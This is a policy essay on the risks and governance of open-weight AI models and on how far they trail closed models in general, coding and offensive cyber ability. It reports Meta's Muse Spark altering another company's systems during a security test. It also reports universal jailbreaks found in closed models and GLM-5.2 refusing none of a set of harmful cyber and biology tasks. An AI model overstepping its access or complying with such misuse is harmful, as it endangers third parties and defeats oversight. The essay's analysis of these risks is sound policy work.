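An open model can be useful to criminals without making crime much worse, if they already have other tools that work about as well. This idea dominated the American debate in 2024. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and older technology. They set out six steps:

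1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with the tools people already have.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

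Kapoor and colleagues used the automated search for software vulnerabilities as one of their worked examples. Attackers already had programs for this, such as fuzzers, which feed software unusual input until it crashes. Defenders used the same programs and would probably use language models too. Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence that open models had made such attacks worse, and concluded that the marginal risk was low. But for sexual images of real people made without their consent, they thought open models had already added considerable risk.

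The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, used the same test in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended leaving them unrestricted while the government collected evidence, compared it with agreed thresholds and prepared to act if a model crossed one.

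The 2024 finding on cyber risk by Kapoor and colleagues does not carry over to the models of 2026. A fuzzer can make a program crash, but somebody still has to work out whether the crash is useful and write the exploit. GLM-5.3 has done that work for flaws in Firefox. CAISI judged even its predecessor, GLM-5.2, to be about as capable in cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February. These capabilities add a lot to the tools that Kapoor and colleagues had in mind.

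GLM-5.3 adds less when measured against a later baseline such as GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, and the next model may add only a little to GLM-5.3. Each developer could then truthfully say that its own release made little difference, even though a year of such releases together made a large one. The test works much better if assessors fix the baseline at a particular date, or ask whether a model is the first open one to cross a particular threshold. Without one of these changes, it has the same weakness as OpenAI's clause about rivals' releases.

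The step on defence is also harder to settle now. Defenders have used AI to find thousands of flaws, roughly as Kapoor and colleagues expected, but the benefit depends on how quickly users install the fixes. Lambert saw little visible change in actual harm in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. So although the capability that open models add is well documented, evidence of damage from it is limited. Someone who insists on such evidence can still reach the 2024 conclusion, but that standard is risky because nobody can undo a release once the damage appears.

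The NTIA's plan has a similar timing problem. CAISI does much of the monitoring that the NTIA wanted, and it finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out. An assessment finished after release is too late to inform the decision to release that model, though it can inform a decision about the next one.

### The case for limits

The main argument for limits is that a developer that publishes a dangerous model cannot undo the mistake, while one that holds back a harmless model loses some customers and can still publish it later. Closed models fail as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks when it examined Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But Google and xAI can repair these models because they run them themselves.

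Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, drew the opposite lesson from the attack on his company. "AI safety won’t be solved by any single company working in secret," he said in OpenAI's announcement, and he called for every defender to have broad access to AI. He has also argued that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, thinks this is overstated. His organisation had just tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology that could be used for harm, and the model refused none of the tasks. He told reporters that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware crew, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

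Delangue and Papadatos seem to have different defenders in mind. Delangue's argument fits the maintainers of widely used software, who can fix a flaw once and protect everyone who updates. It also fits a company like his own, whose engineers can use a new model during an attack. A hospital may have a small computer department, old equipment that it can't take offline, and suppliers who must approve each change. Having the weights of GLM-5.3 would do little about these problems, while a ransomware crew could start using the model straight away. Papadatos is more convincing about organisations of this kind, of which there are many. But limiting release helps them only if it keeps capable models from attackers, which one country may not be able to do alone.

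The strongest objection to limits, made in a Just Security essay, is that ending the development of open-weight models in the United States probably would not slow China's progress and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. This seems right, since Chinese companies already publish most of the best open models. The objection counts against a ban by one country, but less against a short delay before release or a limit that both countries adopt.

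Developers also have options between publishing everything at once and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends "responsible openness", with tiered release among its themes, alongside investment in technical safeguards and in society's preparedness. Z.ai did something like tiered release when it gave security partners GLM-5.3 two weeks before everyone else. A developer can also try to build hard-to-remove limits into the weights before release.

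### What governments have tried, and whom it reaches

Any government that wants to limit open release has to deal with developers in other countries and copies people already have. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Measure | Where it stands | Can it bind a developer abroad? | Can it reach downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary testing before release | Completed in August; open models exempt | No | No |
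| US export order on a named model | Used in June on two Anthropic models, since restored | Not one outside US jurisdiction | No |
| US ban on official use of Chinese models | Bills in Congress | No, it only costs the developer sales | Only those used by government and covered contractors |
| US limits on renting advanced chips | In force since 19 November | Indirectly, by slowing its next model | No |
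| EU AI Act | In force, with extra duties for the most capable models | In law, if it offers the model in the EU | No |
| Chinese limits on overseas access | Under discussion in July | Yes, if the developer is Chinese | No |

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asked agencies to agree a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to be covered, using classified tests of cyber capability. The order does not mention open weights, and it rules out using these provisions to require a licence for publishing a model.

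The White House framework for testing AI models covered only closed models when officials showed it to companies in August, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending it to open models. The White House has kept the text secret (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The framework may not be entirely voluntary for American companies. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration approved a wide launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai have no such reason to cooperate. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who thought the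 framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models.

The exemption means the government reviews closed models but not open-weight ones, even though developers can't withdraw weights once they are published. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1 is closed, and during a security test it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would exempt it from review. Testing what an open model can do without its safeguards would help the government decide whether to worry about its release. Some people say testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards, but that is a fair objection only to testing the safeguards themselves.

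MacCarthy would require every model to pass a safety assessment and ban those that fail. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* likewise proposes requiring such tests for access to the American market. MacCarthy accepts that a US ban could not reach offshore companies, but it could reach Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies, where most people get or run these models. He compares this to gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals ignore them. A ban would probably stop many unskilled users, who depend on a convenient host, but an organised group could keep the copy it already had or download another from a site abroad.

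The June export order worked on Anthropic because the company runs its own models and has to obey American law, but the order's legal basis was doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a "strained fit" for access to a hosted model, and notes that in May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the rule that would have created an export category for model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that this category excluded models whose weights were public, so it would not have helped with open-weight models anyway. An order could perhaps stop an American company from publishing weights, but it would not bind Z.ai, which uploads its weights from Beijing.

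**Measures against Chinese models.** US lawmakers and officials have discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not banned these models or put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation.

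Congress has taken up narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would keep listed Chinese models, and any model substantially derived from them, out of the Defense Department. Zhou expects some contractors to drop Chinese models as a precaution. These bills address the risk of relying on Chinese models but would not stop attackers from using them.

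**Chips and distillation.** The United States has more influence over models that Chinese companies have yet to train. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate. Chinese companies can rent them in data centres outside China, and on 15 November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule to close that route (BIS, 2026). Data centres now need a licence to provide companies headquartered in China with significant computing power from advanced American chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

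Anthropic has meanwhile made its models harder to distil, and it estimates that the new defences cut the reasoning others can extract by 90 to 99%. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers under pressure from both directions. If the pressure works, their models will fall further behind the frontier. The chip rule is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to see any effect on new models.

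**The EU AI Act.** On paper, European law is the strictest. The AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some of its documentation requirements, but not if the model poses "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk, and the European Commission can add others based on their capabilities. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

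These duties apply to foreign developers that offer a model in the EU, which under the Commission's guidelines includes uploading it to a public site for download. From August 2026 the Act allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company with European customers has good reason to comply, but one with no staff or assets in Europe could ignore a fine. A recall could stop downloads from cooperative sites, but it would not delete copies already downloaded.

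Only the Chinese government can directly stop the companies behind GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek from publishing model weights. In July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. According to Quartz (2026), the talks covered both open-weight and closed models and had produced no timetable or firm plan. Officials also discussed penalties for leaking or stealing the technology (Nusca, 2026, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*).

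Beijing may have been more interested in controlling a strategic asset than in safety when it considered limiting access to advanced models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing had watched Washington manage the release of models like Mythos and wanted similar powers. China's existing AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. MacCarthy hopes the two governments can agree on narrow technical risks such as cyberattacks, and saw an opportunity in the safety talks they had planned for September. He thinks the United States weakens its position by exempting open models at home. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have kept publishing weights, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3 after the July talks and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

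## How far open models trail in general and coding ability

Controls on closed models can delay misuse only until open-weight models catch up. On broad sets of public tests, the best open models of 2026 have mostly been two to six months behind the best closed models on general sale. On tests with private questions, the lag is closer to eight to ten months. Open models seem to be closest in coding, although most of the evidence comes from public tests.

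### How to calculate the lag

The usual method is to take an open model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the dates. If the open model came out on date *D* and the closed model on date *T*, then:

*lag = D − T*

In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the developer yaroslavvb applied this method to the Intelligence Index, a score that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compiles from a range of tests. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to reach that score, on 5 March, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months.

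Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is backward-looking. It measures how long open models took to close an earlier gap, so it doesn't predict when an open model would reach 60. The next nine points could take much more or much less time. The length of a head start depends on the forward-looking lag, which is the time from today's best closed model to the first open model that matches it. Nobody can measure that until the open model exists.

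Forecasts of the lag have varied widely. Six days after GLM-5.2 came out, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the recent trend on the Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. In July, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its April release, depending on whether the trend line followed the fastest-improving companies or China as a whole.

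Dborin's doubts were justified. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days. The estimate uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which compares models over time on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier.

By Raschka's figures, K3.1 Pro was already above Fable 5's level when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, so open models took at most 148 days, or nearly five months, to match Fable 5.

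The measured lag depends on the day chosen. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Counting from K3.1 Pro's launch on 23 October instead gives 52 days. Estimates that use only release days, like yaroslavvb's, therefore measure the lag at its low points, while an average over every day also includes its growth between releases.

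### The main estimates

Artificial Analysis chooses how much weight each test gets in its Intelligence Index. Epoch AI instead fits a statistical formula to get its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts AI models and tests on the same scale. The formula assumes that a model with capability *C* will score about

*1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))*

on a test with difficulty *d*. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise around that point. Epoch fits these numbers to all the available scores together, so it can rate a model that hasn't taken every test, and success on a hard test counts for more.

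In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot over that period. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

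For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the most recent record-holding closed model that was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these samples. The average lag was four months, and the average capability gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

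The 5% rule favors open models, because one can count as having caught up with a closed model that is probably still better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, which is closer to what most people mean by catching up, the lag rose to six months.

Estimates for a single model can also differ by months. Raschka put Kimi K3 95 days behind on the Progress Index, while scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. scaling01 attributes much of the difference between its two estimates to Kimi K3's strength in agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The ECI also draws on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a closed model seven months older.

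In a comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The researchers set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. This gave them about 110 measurements.

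| Measure | Lag | Closed models counted |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3.5 months on average | Those with enough public test scores |
| ECI, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average, 6 by the stricter rule | Those with enough public test scores |
| Intelligence Index, June 2026 (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 | Those on the index |
| ECI, July 2026 (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview included, but too far ahead to affect the result |
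| Progress Index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Publicly available models only |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones | Those with published scores |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the firm treats as the start of the current era of agents. But they took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out a few weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the firm's tests. Three eras are also very few to base a trend on.

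In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), Lambert thought the lag was holding steady at about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine. Epoch's two averages don't show whether the lag has changed, because the difference between them is well within the uncertainty of the earlier one.

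These figures are for the largest open models, and smaller ones lag further. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a single consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in September 2026 the best model that fits on one graphics chip was 23 points below the top score on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one server was ten points below it.

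### Why public tests may flatter open models

Once a test's questions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce answers from that data instead of working them out. Developers can also train a model for a test without using its questions. Cloutier and colleagues describe model makers building training environments that closely resemble the tasks in a public benchmark. The model gets better at those tasks, but may improve much less at other work.

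Closed developers can do this too, so it affects the lag only if open developers do it more. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that Chinese open-weight companies focus slightly more on benchmark scores than their American rivals do, because they need to look close to the frontier to attract funding and users. Epoch warns that its ECI estimate of the lag may be too low for this reason, since open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. In September 2026, Epoch reported a lag of about seven months on its own visual reasoning test, which asks models about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

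Private tests, by contrast, can make open models look further behind than they are. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosts that promise not to store data, and a host that has set a model up badly can lower its score without anyone noticing. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, which may have helped its closed models. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of crossing a threshold early by luck. The estimated gap of eight to ten months may therefore be somewhat too long. Still, the private figure is probably the better guide to how a model will do on problems its developer did not prepare for.

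### Coding

SWE-bench, the best-known family of coding tests, gives a model a reported problem in a real program and runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. The software vendor Kimchi reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified and that Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 80.2%. These scores are hard to interpret because, as Lambert points out, a large share of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

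Newer coding tests are harder and often ask an agent to complete a whole job through a command line. Open models have come very close to closed ones on several of them:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Kimi K3: 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8 | Mozilla |
| FrontierSWE | Kimi K3: 81.2 | Fable 5: 86.6 | Mozilla |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 65.7% | Claude Opus 5.5: 66.4% | Moonshot AI |
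| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 65.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 58.2% | Moonshot AI |

In October, open models barely trailed on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and K3.1 Pro was well ahead of OpenAI's model. However, Moonshot published these results itself, and Mozilla notes that model developers ran most of the tests behind its comparison of Kimi K3 with closed models. There is also evidence from outside Moonshot. Kimi K3 went straight to the top of an arena ranking in which developers compare website code from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

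Open models that come close to the frontier in coding do less well in other areas. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2, which was close to the leading closed models on long coding tasks, trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by about ten percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Kimi K3 was near the top in coding but weak on FrontierMath. In February, Lambert had said he expected coding to be the one area where open models stayed close.

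He gave two reasons. Developers everywhere can train on the enormous amount of public code on GitHub. They can also check a model's code automatically by running it against tests, and reward the model when the code passes. This makes coding well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and a company can do a great deal of this training without paying experts to grade answers.

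The gap in coding may also look smaller than it is because so many coding tests are public. The comparison of 17 benchmarks could not distinguish between these explanations. Open models were furthest behind in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks in the comparison were private.

The best private evidence on coding comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR judged DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 to be about level with the best models from late 2024. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a horizon of just under an hour, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model more than eight months older. These lags are much longer than those on public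 coding tests, and closer to the six to seven months that Barry found for offensive cyber capability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

METR's results for open models are old. In the summer of 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking was still the newest open model in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because METR has limited capacity and needs a reliable host that stores no data. Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's measurements and estimated a lag of 4.4 months, but for 2026 this assumes that open models kept improving at their earlier rate. The models that did well on Terminal-Bench could have closed most of the gap since then. A METR result for one of them would be more informative than another public score.

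Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, gives a reason to expect closed models to pull ahead in coding. Developers increasingly train their models on the kind of work people give to agents. Anthropic and OpenAI run the popular coding agents Claude Code and Codex, so they can see where agents fail and could train directly on users' feedback. Moonshot and DeepSeek learn something similar from customers of their own services, but nothing from people who run their models privately or through another host.

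The experience of SemiAnalysis staff gives this view some support. In August they still preferred Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work, despite Kimi K3's strong results on the firm's own tests. They attributed this preference to Anthropic's better tools as well as the model. An attacker who pairs an open model with a good harness might gain part of that advantage.

### What keeps open models behind, and what could change it

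**Computing power.** The lag is surprisingly short given how much more closed developers spend on computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much as Z.ai and MiniMax (another Chinese developer of open models) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how companies with so much less computing power could keep up. They could invent better methods than the leaders, but that takes many experiments, which also need computing power.

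Copying other companies' methods is easier. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might need three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

Those delays may be getting shorter. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap is narrowing partly because much of the progress now comes from further training after a model's release. K3.1 Pro fits this account, since Moonshot made it by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training and launched it only 14 weeks after the original. But if post-training keeps needing more computing power, the American rule on renting chips could slow this progress.

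Epoch roughly estimates that distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, can cut the computing needed several times over, but probably not tenfold. It works less well when the new model is much smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion weights trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. How much distillation helped these companies is disputed. The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues that it shortens the expensive last stage of getting from a strong model to one near the frontier, and that it accounts for a meaningful part of Chinese companies' advantage over American open models.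 Sequoia also credits the Chinese companies' researchers, computing power and own training methods.

Interconnects calls distillation "not a panacea" and doubts that restricting it would determine how far behind open models are. Reinforcement learning has become more important, and it has a model learn mostly from its own attempts. Developers still have to build the practice tasks and pay for the computing. But scaling01 points out that a company can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's answers, which would bring some of the benefit of distillation to reinforcement learning.

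Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out on 1 December, compared with 64 days for Moonshot's K3.1 Pro at its release. Computing power alone can't explain the difference, because Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of it. The difference fits Sequoia's claim about distillation, but Moonshot may simply be better at training models. The next Chinese models will be a clearer test, because their developers have to work around Anthropic's new defences against distillation. If those models keep pace, distillation probably mattered less than Anthropic suggests.

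Interconnects forecast that Chinese open-weight companies would start having trouble raising money as early as late 2026, and that the effects would show up in their models three to nine months later. If so, open models' lag behind the frontier could start to grow in 2027 even if nothing else changed.

A company can also stop publishing its best weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but the company later moved towards closed models. Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success with R1. Because only a few companies are near the front, one or two such decisions could change the lag by months, even if what Chinese developers know how to build stays the same.

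**Closed models held back from release.** Most published estimates measure the gap from the date a closed model becomes available to the public. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before selected partners and more than three months before the public got Fable 5. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed so close to the frontier in July partly because American companies were holding back stronger models. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new. They estimate that about 114 days passed between Mythos's training and Fable 5's release, compared with the 218 days OpenAI took to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model.

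Defenders' head start should be measured from the date they get access. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, or slightly more so. If that is right, selected defenders had access to this level of general ability from 7 April. The weights of K3.1 Pro came out 211 days later, so these defenders had a head start of at most seven months, compared with at most five for people who had to wait for Fable 5.

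Closed developers can use their strongest models to speed up AI research before anyone else has them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers".

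Open developers will get some of the same benefit. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was already at the frontier, alongside Fable 5, in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that is useful for research. But open developers will usually be working with models some months older than those the leading closed companies use internally.

If progress speeds up, the same lag in months will mean a larger gap in ability. Mozilla assumed that closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag meant that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, a 4.4-month lag would mean tasks about 2.3 times as long.

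## How far open models trail in offensive cyber capability

Attackers need more than programming skill. Since July 2026, government institutes and companies have also tested how well open-weight models find flaws, turn them into exploits and move through a network. Most of the lags they found were between four and seven months when the comparison included closed models available only to selected partners. Open models came closest to closed ones in finding flaws. They were slower to catch up in writing exploits and carrying out long attacks, but narrowed both gaps considerably during the autumn.

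### GLM-5.2 on short tasks and a long attack

In July, AISI published its first estimate of how far open models trail in cyber capability. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best closed models on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack.

The 70 short tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on web applications, and cryptography. Someone with a technical background but little security experience can usually solve the easiest 18, and the hardest eight normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, though the match is least certain at the hardest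 level because it has so few tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

For the long attack, AISI ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", its 32-step corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. It stalled there, about where Opus 4.5 had. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for cyber tasks. The range of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model, and the runner-up was further behind on long attacks.

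AISI has far fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the result on long attacks as weaker evidence. It also can't tell why a model stalls, and GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. Even so, the lag had shrunk since 2025, when AISI's internal tests put open models released between January and September six to ten months behind.

On 8 July, CAISI had also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, using different tests. CAISI combines results from several tests into one score, with a method similar to that of Epoch's capabilities index. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model has a 20% chance, a model 400 points ahead has about a 71% chance.

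CAISI's two main cyber tests are both public, so GLM-5.2's developers could have trained for them. On a software-engineering test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6. This is a reason to treat four months as a low estimate, though it doesn't show that GLM-5.2's cyber scores are inflated.

CAISI's figures also show that the leading model depends on the skill tested. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview and 39.3% for GLM-5.2. On exploit development, Mythos Preview led with 57.2%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 40.7% and GLM-5.2 with 21.4%.

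### Kimi K3 and the gap in exploits

The exploit test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones that its exploits reach. The early milestones include crashing the program, and the last is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the program run any code they like. As the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* explains, such tests measure how well a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. They don't measure whether it can find unknown flaws.

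On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a week after Moonshot launched it. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both exploits and long attacks but was far behind the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores as 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

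On "The Last Ones", the average attempt got as far as step 17 with Kimi K3, step 11 with GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 with the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

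The two institutes did not convert these results into months, but earlier tests allow a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the same range in AISI's spring tests, which puts Kimi K3 about five months behind by average progress. Measured by first completion, the gap is only a little over three months, since AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the range. This second figure understates Kimi K3's lag, because Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts in later testing, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Kimi K3's one-in-ten success rate might not matter to an attacker who needs one success and can make many attempts, but it would matter to one who can try only once.

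The assessment covered less than usual because of how the two institutes had to run Kimi K3. The model's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so it is much less certain than other models' scores.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, ran its own copy of Kimi K3 on three sets of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 did well on single technical tasks and became the first open-weight model to complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench, the company's test of attacks with many dependent stages. GLM-5.2 had completed none. At the end of 2025, every model with public results had scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Closed models first completed scenarios in early 2026, so open models reached this point roughly half a year later.

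Kimi K3 completed none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest set, which involve open-ended vulnerability research on real software. It made progress but did not produce a confirmed attack. Irregular thinks open models mainly lack the reliability to keep a long operation on track and recover from setbacks, rather than basic knowledge of security. That would also explain why GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for eleven steps and then stopped.

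### GLM-5.3 and the comparison with Mythos Preview

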